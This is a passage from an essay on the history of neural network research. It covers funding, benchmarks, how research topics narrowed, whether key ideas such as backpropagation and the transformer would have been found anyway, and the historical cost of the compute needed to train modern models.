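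During the second decline, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported part of the minority. CIFAR is an unusual funder because it pays for groups of scientists at different universities to work on a common question. Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship", which let him do research alongside his teaching. Canada's national research council for science and engineering also supported him.

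In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its first summer school, in 2005, took 28 students for a week. The programme gave researchers in an unfashionable field colleagues and a way to find students, which can matter as much as equipment when few departments are hiring.

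Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which naturally presents its own role favourably. Others, such as Microsoft's handwriting team and Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland, kept working on neural networks without CIFAR's support. That support therefore seems to have affected who led the revival more than whether it happened.

### What shared benchmarks did

A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring results on it, so that different groups can compare their methods. Language researchers worked without benchmarks for a long time. Gururaja and colleagues' older interviewees remembered a small field in which everybody knew each other, DARPA gave money without asking for particular results, and a program impressed people by doing something no machine had done before. Benchmarks spread in the 1990s as the field outgrew this system. One interviewee recalled that after Anthony Tether became DARPA's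 director in 2001, grants came with annual tests.

Benchmarks at first hindered neural network research. Some interviewees blamed benchmarks for keeping neural networks out of language research until 2011, because funders had little patience with ideas that didn't score well immediately. Others thought benchmarks had helped the field greatly by exposing methods that were elegant but performed badly.

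Benchmarks sped up the return of neural networks once the networks scored well on them. In 1970 Block and Minsky couldn't agree on whether parity was a fair test. AlexNet, by contrast, won on a test that its competitors had already accepted by entering the ImageNet contest. Vision researchers who doubted the theoretical arguments for neural networks could still see that the networks made fewer mistakes.

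The contest also changed what counted as a good method. Suppose one method gets 70% of answers right after training on a thousand images and 80% after a million, while another gets 60% and then 90%. Which method ranks higher depends on the size of the dataset. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet moved the whole field towards tests with plenty of data and compute, where neural networks do best. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) warn of the resulting feedback loop, in which benchmarks and a particular type of model reinforce each other.

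Bernard Koch and David Peterson have called the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field with a single accepted way of showing that something is true. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument that methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded rapidly after about 2014, partly because benchmarks reward accuracy and developers can quite reliably make a neural network more accurate by making it larger. If only record accuracy leads to a good publication, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

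Small improvements on a benchmark may be due to chance. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas over scores, cites evidence that changing the random numbers at the start of training can alter a result by more than the reported gain. AlexNet's lead was far too large to explain by chance, but many later papers claimed leads of a point or two.

### How narrow AI research has become

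A simple way to measure how narrow a research field is, or how diverse, is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. With ten equally popular topics, that chance is 90%. If one topic grows to 55% of papers and the other nine shrink to 5% each, it falls to 67.5%.

Klinger and colleagues used a computer model to sort AI papers from a large public archive into topics, then measured the diversity of those topics in several ways. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing quickly. Research involving companies tended to cover a narrower range of topics than university research and was more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other AI methods, on health and on AI's effects on society.

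Their paper, last revised in January 2022, predates ChatGPT. It also measures topics rather than methods. If researchers in vision, language and biology all switched to transformers, the number of methods could fall while papers still covered just as many topics.

Several more recent studies measure the role of companies:

- *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The recent fall may only mean that companies publish less at conferences.
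- *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a marked rise since about 2010 in papers written jointly by companies and universities. By 2019 Alibaba had overtaken Microsoft's laboratory in Asia as the most frequent company partner.
- *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists earlier studies with mixed conclusions. One, covering 115,234 papers, found that companies increasingly dominate AI research. Another found that papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive, meaning roughly that later work builds on them instead of on their predecessors.

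Public and non-profit institutions still pay for most published AI research, but companies have more influence than their 9% share of funding suggests. They also employ researchers, own the largest computers and maintain the software that everyone uses. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, whom Klinger and colleagues cite, describe a "compute divide" between companies and elite universities on one side and smaller institutions on the other. Counts of papers also leave out research that companies keep secret.

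In a growing field, an approach can gain researchers even as its share of them falls. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors in the main language-processing venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. If an approach had fallen from 20% of these authors to 2% over that time, the number of people working on it would still have risen from 143 to about 357, though they might have found it harder to get jobs or attention.

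### Harmful narrowing or ordinary progress

A field should use a method that works once it has found one. Most of the methods that faded after 2012 were worse at recognising images and speech, and keeping equal numbers of researchers on each method would have wasted a lot of effort. Even the many obvious applications are useful, since they show where a method fails. Company papers are also more disruptive, which suggests that researchers can do original work within a narrow range of topics.

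A field can, however, mistake extra effort for a better method. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, in which a program learns to judge how similar two things are. For more than a decade, new methods appeared to beat old ones, but most of the improvement disappeared once researchers accounted for the additional compute. In image recognition, an older type of network became competitive with transformers after engineers gave it some of the same improvements.

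Other methods can be worth keeping even when one is clearly the best. If two methods are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so a scientist can be much more confident when they agree. Two versions of the same method are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Counting topics can't settle this argument, because healthy convergence and harmful narrowing both reduce diversity. Better evidence would come from:

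- retesting abandoned methods on equal terms with their successors;
- following papers that reviewers accepted. If reviewers demand more from unusual papers, those they accept should turn out better on average than accepted papers on the usual method;
- funding some unusual proposals by lottery, then comparing their results with those of similar proposals that lost;
- tracking how much improvement each additional researcher or unit of compute brings. If returns on the main method fall for years and hardly anyone leaves it, habit or career pressure is the likely reason.

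Nobody has published a set of results like this for AI as a whole. Current evidence shows that the field is concentrated and that companies have great influence in it, but it doesn't show that this concentration has led the field to miss a better method.

### Without the controversy or without the minority

Neural networks would still have declined in the United States in the 1960s if Papert had stayed in Geneva instead of joining MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky had never written *Perceptrons*. Widrow would still have been unable to train two layers and had success with filters. The Stanford Research Institute would probably have changed direction too, though perhaps later.

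Without a supposed proof against them, neural networks would have been a less risky choice for students and grant reviewers in the 1970s, and a few more American groups might have kept working on them. Some of these groups would probably have been in engineering departments, where Widrow's training rule was already useful. The revival of the 1980s might then have had more engineers and fewer psychologists among its leaders, and been less separate from the rest of AI.

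ARPA funding for Rosenblatt would have been a bigger change. Yovits and Denicoff both doubted that more money would have achieved much, but they had worked for the office that declined to provide it. Even if the money hadn't led to a training rule, it could have put neural network researchers in the same buildings as symbolic AI researchers, with access to the same computers and students.

If CIFAR had not offered Hinton a fellowship in 1987, he might have stayed in the United States, and Toronto would probably not have produced AlexNet. LeCun and Ng could have led a revival elsewhere, although both later benefited from CIFAR's programme. Cireşan's group, which was more independent of CIFAR, could also have led one, and a European laboratory might then have become the centre of the field. Canada's national AI strategy and its three AI institutes grew out of the community around Hinton and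 his colleagues, so they would have been smaller or might not have existed.

If the few remaining neural network researchers had all given up in the late 1990s, the old papers would have survived, but few people would have known how to make the networks work or been able to teach others. Companies with large amounts of data and computing power would have been best placed to relearn these skills, as Microsoft's early work suggests. Neural networks might then have returned as a company technology, with universities trying to catch up from the start. Instead, a university group used two gaming cards to show what neural networks could do, and by then academics in several countries could already train the students that companies wanted to hire.

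## Whether the key ideas would have been found anyway

Several people found backpropagation, the method that brought neural networks back in the 1980s, so the revival didn't depend on any one of them having the idea. The transformer came from a single team at Google. Without that team, progress in AI might have been delayed until someone else designed a transformer, or researchers might have got nearly as far with a different network.

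### Backpropagation

At least five people or groups had some version of backpropagation by 1986, though they didn't all have the same thing:

- 1970: Seppo Linnainmaa, in a master's thesis in Helsinki, showed how to find the effect of every step of a calculation on its result by working backwards from the end. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, not neural networks.
- 1974: Paul Werbos developed the same kind of backward calculation in a doctoral thesis at Harvard and used it to fit a model of political behaviour. In 1982 Werbos published a proposal to train neural networks with it.
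- 1982: David Parker described the method in an invention report at Stanford, which became an MIT technical report in 1985.
- 1985: Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published a related procedure in French. It sent target values back through the network instead of gradients.
- 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the modern form in *Nature*, with examples of what their networks had learned.

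The mathematics of backpropagation was hard to miss. It is the chain rule applied in an efficient order, and control engineers were already using similar calculations in the early 1960s to plan flight paths. Yet in the same decade Widrow's group couldn't train two layers, partly because the units in its networks were either on or off. If a unit switches on at 0.5, raising its input from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change its output, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the weights. The chain rule became useful for training multilayer networks only after someone replaced these units with smooth ones.

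Someone also had to show that the method was worth using. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Units in its middle layers came to represent nationality and generation, though nobody had told the network about either. Werbos had no such result when he visited Minsky in the early 1970s. As Werbos later recalled, he offered to write a joint paper on networks with several layers, but Minsky wasn't interested.

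Losing any one of the five would probably not have kept the method out of AI for long. But someone could probably have made a similar demonstration in the 1970s, since the family-tree network had only a few hundred connections. People reached the idea independently, but when researchers took it seriously depended on who was working on neural networks and what they chose to try.

### Three ideas from 2013 to 2015

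By the 2010s many more people were working on neural networks, and the gaps between discoveries had shrunk to months or weeks.

The closest case is the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new data, such as images, from random numbers. Training it requires a gradient for a random draw, which ordinary backpropagation can't supply. The solution is to write the draw as

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

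where the network calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that doesn't depend on the network. Raising $\mu$ by 0.1 now raises $z$ by 0.1, so backpropagation works as usual. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam released this method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind released theirs, which they had developed independently, less than four weeks later.

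Residual connections made very deep networks trainable. If the gradient shrinks by a tenth at each layer, only 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. This gives the gradient a direct path back. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland published highway networks, in which adjustable gates control how much of the input passes straight through. That December Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published a version without gates and won the ImageNet contest with a network of up to 152 layers. They described highway networks as concurrent work. The LSTM had used a similar additive path from one time step to the next since 1997.

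Attention began as a repair to translation networks, which had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at every word of the original. For each word it writes, it gives the original words weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and combines their vectors $h_i$ into

$$c = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

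"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate", published in September 2014, described a network that used attention to weight the words of the source sentence as it produced each word of the translation. To translate "cat", the network might put 0.8 of the weight on that word and spread the rest over its neighbours. A month later, groups at DeepMind and Facebook published networks that looked up stored information in related ways. Alex Graves had used a simpler form of attention in 2013 to generate handwriting.

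These teams read the same papers and used similar hardware, so they were less independent than Linnainmaa and Werbos. Even so, removing any one of them would probably have delayed the field by months. They could also quickly show that their ideas were useful, because they had benchmarks to test them on and large companies were looking for improvements.

### How close others were to the transformer

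"Attention Is All You Need", published in June 2017, introduced the transformer, which combined attention with residual connections and removed the LSTM's step-by-step reading. Other researchers had already used most of these parts. In January 2016 a group in Edinburgh applied attention between the words of a single text, though still inside an LSTM. Later that year a Google team used attention without recurrence in a small network that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both this network and the transformer.

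Facebook came closest to the transformer of any group outside Google. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Jonas Gehring and colleagues released a translation network made of convolutions, with attention in every layer of the half that generated the translation. It could train on all positions of a text in parallel, and it beat Google's LSTM system.

At least two large companies were moving away from the LSTM toward designs that fit the hardware better, as the transformer also did. But nobody else is known to have had the complete design. Without the Google team, researchers might have kept improving convolutions or LSTMs with attention for some time, and how much that delay would have mattered depends on how much better the transformer was.

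### Measuring the transformer's advantage

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs $C$ FLOPs to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs only $C/f$, the gain is $f$. For example, a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. The gain can vary with scale, so it is written as a function $f(C)$.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured algorithmic progress in two ways. The first was to replace the parts of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer parts made little difference. For example, the newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer function inside each layer gave 1.17.

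Multiplying the separate gains from four such parts predicts that the modern transformer needs 3.55 times less compute than one built like the 2017 original, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. The parts of each design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern transformer than it did in an old one. If researchers had missed one of these refinements, they would therefore have lost less efficiency than its separate gain suggests.

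In the second experiment they trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each design reached with compute $C$:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 stands for the part of the text that no model can predict. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, which is about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM and 1,700 times as much for the transformer. Each halving therefore makes the transformer's advantage in compute about 18 times larger.

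The transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which it can reach with about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, and a factor of 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute available in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

According to the same curves, the improvements between 2012 and 2023 multiply to a factor of 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, smaller improvements whose effect doesn't grow with scale account for 2.6, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for the remaining 3.7. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of a tenfold increase in compute for a larger model, with about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind found with its Chinchilla model that parameters and text should grow by roughly equal factors.

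The switch to transformers accounts for 8.5 of the 11.7 total doublings. This makes the transformer look pivotal, because no other single idea contributed nearly as much and its advantage kept growing for years after 2017 without further inventions.

### Why 352 is probably the wrong number for a world without transformers

The LSTM runs all used less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs, but the curve for 2023 extends their results to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and was 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026.

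A more basic problem is that they used a plain, single-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Two layers did worse at every size they tried, but their largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, and more layers might help a bigger one. They also passed gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time. They say that they found very little research on scaling up LSTMs and that better settings could narrow the gap.

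The best alternative to the transformer in 2017 was much stronger than a plain LSTM. Google's 2016 translation system had eight LSTM layers in both its encoder and its decoder, with residual connections and attention. Comparing the transformer with a plain LSTM exaggerates its advantage, much as Fogel's figures show a many times larger saving from railways when they are compared with wagons alone rather than with the boats that were also available.

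Some of the study's choices, however, favor the LSTM. The study counts operations instead of time, so it leaves out the LSTM's poor speed on GPUs. Its texts were only 128 tokens long, which limits how much earlier text attention can use. With longer texts, or with costs measured in dollars, the plain LSTM might have done even worse.

The study also tries to explain an estimate that may be wrong. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That implies a 22,000-fold gain in total. But their 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, and a halving time of 22 months implies only about a 40-fold gain over the same period.

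Ho now also doubts the method, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The 22,000 figure therefore only weakly supports the 3,360 figure, especially since they differ by a factor of 6.5.

Better data may explain part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in models, and credited more of the progress to data. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the comparison doesn't include the switch from LSTMs. Still, it suggests that researchers with a weaker network could have partly compensated by collecting and filtering text more carefully.

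### Whether more compute would have revealed it

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought's reply to the study, treats the transformer's growing advantage as a reason to think it was bound to appear. A threefold gain is easy to overlook because a well-tuned older method can hide it. A 1,000-fold gain would be obvious even if a poor implementation reduced it to 100-fold. As compute grew, people would therefore have needed less skill to notice that transformers were better.

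This argument is convincing about the long run. But part of the growth in compute was a result of the transformer, because companies paid for larger training runs after seeing what the previous ones could do. If LSTMs had improved as slowly as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, companies would have had less reason to build the machines that made the transformer's advantage so large.

Researchers didn't need such machines to recognise the transformer's advantage. It was already 7.9 times at about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, which a good graphics card of 2017 could perform within minutes. Anyone who built a transformer and tuned it properly could have seen that it was better. The difficult part was thinking of it and believing that attention could replace both recurrence and convolutions.

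Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that the switch to transformers made a huge difference and doubts that much else did. He guesses that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, leaving aside better data, longer texts and faster code. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques that the study hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that may give a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that most of these techniques came after the period the study covers.

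Forethought disputes one of the small factors. The study estimates that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, give a twofold gain at any scale. Of two other papers Forethought cites, one estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain grows with compute. If either is right, the transformer was not the only important idea whose value depended on scale.

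Byrnes also plausibly explains why the mistake about model size lasted until 2022. It mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. According to Forethought, the two rules were about equally good at $10^{20}$ FLOPs but differed by a factor of 10 or more for the largest models. So people corrected the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter.

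Byrnes connects this to an older disagreement about how quickly researchers use up the good ideas available to them. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, might nearly catch up with that year's machine learning in three years. Byrnes thinks the history of language models somewhat supports this view, but he makes an exception for changes of approach that are hard to think of, which could include the transformer.

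### An LSTM that kept up

Stephen Merity, an independent researcher, tried to find out what would have happened if the Google team had never published. He took an LSTM that had been among the best language models a few years earlier and improved it on a single graphics card (Merity, 2019, *Single Headed Attention RNN*).

The test was to predict each character in a section of Wikipedia, after training on 90 million other characters. The score is in bits per character, and lower is better. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. An attention head is one set of attention weights, and a typical transformer has many.

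| Network | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Mogrifier LSTM (no attention) | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Merity's LSTM with one attention head | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM with four attention heads | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 39 million | 1.02 |
| Sparse Transformer | 95 million | 0.99 |

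Merity's LSTM, which had one attention head, came within 2% of a 12-layer transformer of similar size after about half a day of training. Better transformers were still clearly ahead. Merity had done very little tuning, and he complained that nobody had written fast kernels for the kinds of LSTM he wanted to try. In his alternative history, engineers would have spent those two years speeding up LSTMs.

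Attention accounts for most of the result. Merity didn't tune the version without it, so the drop from 1.330 to 1.076 exaggerates its effect, but even the carefully tuned Mogrifier LSTM reached only 1.146. Attention was introduced three years before the transformer, so it would have been available anyway. Merity's network also used a modified version of the transformer's feed-forward layer, which might not have existed without the transformer.

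The test is also too small to be strong evidence about large language models. If the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute, an LSTM could come close to a transformer at 50 million parameters and still fall far behind at 50 billion.

### Recurrent networks at full size

More recent experiments have used far more compute. In the most extensive, *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs (a redesigned LSTM) with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. The largest runs used $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, more than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curve for the plain LSTM.

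The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the xLSTM's grows only in proportion to the length, which left compute for a larger xLSTM. The tested version also doesn't depend on its own previous output, as an ordinary LSTM does, so it can be trained in parallel.

Sepp Hochreiter, a member of the team, co-invented the LSTM, and several members work for a company that develops xLSTMs. They compared the xLSTM with a fairly standard transformer design from 2023, without a mixture of experts, and measured only the loss, not how well the models answered questions or wrote programs. But they took direct measurements at a scale where the other study had to extrapolate. Their results suggest that the plain LSTM scaled badly because of its particular design, and not mainly because it read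 text in order.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, identify small state size as a likely cause. A recurrent network stores all its information about earlier inputs in a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state. An ordinary LSTM's state is a single vector, and enlarging it requires many more weights. With 4,096 numbers in the state, a matrix that connects each of them to every other has almost 17 million weights. Newer recurrent networks arrange the state as a grid. A 64-by-64 grid also holds 4,096 numbers, but a matrix that updates it row by row needs only 4,096 weights. Mishra and colleagues gave a recurrent network a grid-shaped state but kept the non-linear step that makes LSTMs hard to run in parallel, and the network's performance improved greatly.

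Even old recurrent cells, such as the LSTM, can do well with enough engineering. In *ParaRNN*, a project at Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train adapted LSTMs in parallel. The computer guesses the state at every position at once, compares each guess with the state implied by the guess before it, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method was up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program. Their models with 7 billion parameters predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. To make the corrections practical to compute, they had to simplify the connections within the LSTM's state, so this network also differs somewhat from the LSTM of the 1990s.

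Recurrent networks remain worse than transformers at finding a particular detail in a long text. A transformer stores information about every earlier token and can look up any of it, whereas a recurrent network may have overwritten the detail. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, networks whose state is a vector scored about 20 points lower on such tasks than networks whose state is a grid, and both scored lower than transformers. Most developers who use recurrent layers therefore combine them with some attention layers.

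These hybrids can outperform both of the architectures they combine. In a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing a leading kind of recurrent layer with Mishra and colleagues' layers improved perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5, and replacing just one layer brought similar gains. Recurrent layers of this type can also track things that transformers struggle with, such as the order of several objects after a long series of swaps.

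A world without the transformer could therefore have ended up with something like today's hybrids, by adding attention to LSTMs and then enlarging their state. But the researchers who built the hybrids knew what transformers could do, had much faster chips, and borrowed training recipes and large parts of the design from transformers. Their results show that another route existed, but not how soon anyone would have taken it.

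### Which ideas could have come late

Variational autoencoders, residual connections and attention seem very likely to have been found anyway. So does a language network that trains in parallel, since Facebook had one a month before Google published the transformer. Facebook's network had already dropped recurrence but still relied on convolutions. Replacing them with attention throughout a large network was a less obvious step and could have come noticeably later. Without the transformer, the loss in 2017 would have been much smaller than a factor of 77 if researchers had used an LSTM with attention or Facebook's network instead, although no one has measured the transformer's gain over either at large scale.

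Ideas seem most likely to be delayed when their value isn't apparent at first. More than a decade passed between the invention of backpropagation and a convincing demonstration of it, and researchers couldn't see the right balance between data and model size until training runs became very large.

The grid-shaped state took the longest to catch on. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a network that stores information by adding the product of two vectors to a matrix of temporary weights. Modern recurrent networks, including the xLSTM, fill their grids in much the same way. Few people pursued the idea until around 2020, when researchers looking for a form of attention that needed less computation arrived at nearly the same calculation. Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed out the connection in 2021. By then the transformer had been the standard design for several years, and the older idea came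 back as a way to improve on it.

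## Whether enough computing power existed earlier

Residual connections and networks with grid-shaped memories existed for decades before most researchers saw much use for them. Perhaps computers were too slow to show what these ideas could do. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson (2026) argue that for most of the past 70 years, hardware efficiency, meaning how much calculation a dollar buys, held AI back more than a lack of ideas or money did.

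Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from the preceding ones, and Rosenblatt discussed deep networks in 1962. Researchers complained that their machines were slow. Widrow and a colleague wrote in 1990 that speed limitations "keep such networks relatively small". In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) wrote that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced the field.

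### The price of a modern model in 1946, 2012 and 2026

Brown and Fogelson estimate that a current model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus requires around $10^{26}$ FLOPs and calculate what that much computation would have cost in three different years. They set aside the need for modern algorithms and data.

ENIAC, which its builders completed for the US Army in 1946, cost \$487,000. It drew 150 kilowatts, so nine years of electricity at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about \$237,000. The total is \$724,000, or \$12.3 million in 2026 dollars. At 500 operations per second, ENIAC could do $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations in those nine years if it never stopped. The price of $10^{26}$ operations is therefore

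$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.4 \times 10^{11}} \times \$12.3 \text{ million} \approx \$9 \times 10^{21},$$

or about 9 billion trillion dollars, some 70 million times the world's annual output.

For 2012 they use Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which cost \$97 million and drew 8,200 kilowatts. They assume it lasts seven years and reaches 25% of its theoretical speed. For 2026 they use an H100 that rents for \$1.50 an hour and reaches 40% of its theoretical speed.

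| | ENIAC (1946) | Titan (2012) | H100 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 500 | $6.8 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Price in 2026 dollars | \$12.3 million for nine years | \$180 million for seven years | \$1.50 for one hour |
| Operations for that price | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Price of $10^{26}$ operations | \$9 billion trillion | \$12 billion | \$105 million |

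The price fell about 700-billion-fold between 1946 and 2012, and another 114-fold by 2026. (The post gives the first figure as 719 trillion, which doesn't follow from its own prices.)

MIT FutureTech also compares these gains with growth in investment, which it puts at 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year since. At the earlier rate, investment would have grown by a factor of about 420 billion over 66 years. Efficiency would then have grown only 1.7 times as much as investment before 2012, rather than the almost 2,000 times as much that the post states. But the later rate is far too high for investment, because a training run that cost \$1,000 in 2012 would cost over \$700 billion today. The rates make more sense as growth in the compute that models used. In that case they support the main claim, because cheaper hardware could account for all of the growth before 2012, and higher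 spending for most of it since.

No plausible error in the ENIAC figures would make it possible to train a modern model such as Claude Opus in the 1940s. Slow hardware ruled out such models for decades, but it did not rule out every useful neural network, because some are much smaller. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, counts about 64,000 multiplications for each image in a digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. Including additions and the backward pass, training took roughly 64 billion operations over 167,693 image presentations. A workstation did this in three days in 1989. ENIAC could have done the same amount of arithmetic in about four years, but it had nowhere to store the network's 9,760 parameters.

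### GPT-2 on a supercomputer from 2005

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, was one of the first language models to impress people outside the field. The blogger Dynomight estimates that training it took about $10^{21}$ floating-point operations. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could perform $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ of these operations per second. At that rate, it would have needed about 41 days to perform as many operations as GPT-2's training took.

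That speed comes from a standard benchmark in which a supercomputer solves linear equations, and most programs run more slowly. At 25% of that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken about 165 days. A very good team might have done better. *Large-scale electronic structure calculations of high-Z metals on the BlueGene/L platform* (2006) reports that *Qbox*, a physics program designed for machines of this kind, reached 207 trillion operations per second, or 56.5% of the machine's theoretical peak. At that speed, training would have taken 56 days. Estimates of the compute needed also vary. Those that Dynomight collected run from $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, which would take from a month to more than a year at 25% of the benchmark speed.

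BlueGene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2, but it was split among 65,536 nodes with about half a gigabyte each. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. The usual training method stores four numbers for each one (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages), which takes about 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A single copy of the network would therefore have filled nearly 50 nodes, not counting intermediate results. Programmers would have had to write software, most of which libraries now provide, to split the network across nodes, run more than a thousand copies on different texts and combine their gradients after every step.

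The run would also have been expensive. The contract for BlueGene/L and a second supercomputer was worth \$290 million. If BlueGene/L alone had cost that much and lasted five years, 165 days of its time would have cost \$26 million. OpenAI's run took a week on 32 of Google's TPUs and cost about \$43,000, according to figures from Karpathy quoted by Willison (2026). In 2005, only an organisation with a national laboratory's budget could have trained GPT-2, and the laboratory that owned BlueGene/L had bought it for work on nuclear weapons.

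Better methods would have made it much easier. nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, needs only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs to match GPT-2 on a set of standard tests. BlueGene/L could have done that in a week at 25% utilization. In January 2026 the nanochat run took three hours on eight H100s and cost \$73, about 1/600 of the original price of training GPT-2. If Dynomight's figure for GPT-2 is right, the run needed roughly 25 times fewer operations, and each operation was about 24 times cheaper. Over these seven years, and for a model of this size, better methods and data therefore lowered the price about as much as better hardware did.

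### Where the training text would have come from

One reader of Dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected the training text in 2005. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. It chose the pages by following links that users had recommended on Reddit, a discussion site that opened only in 2005.

Google, at least, had plenty of text. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens, around 200 times as much text as GPT-2's. Their models, which were not neural networks, stored how often short sequences of words occurred, for up to 300 billion sequences, and used the counts to judge which translation sounded most natural. Researchers elsewhere had much less text. In 2006 Google had released such counts from a trillion tokens, but a neural network that learns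 from long passages needs the passages themselves.

Before the web, data was very scarce. From 1972 a speech recognition group at IBM worked on the principle that "There's no data like more data", according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Yet in the early 1980s researchers still considered the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million words, large. People later relied heavily on an archive of the Wall Street Journal from 1987 to 1989, according to Language Log, a blog by linguists. They had it largely thanks to Bill Dunn, an executive at the newspaper's publisher.

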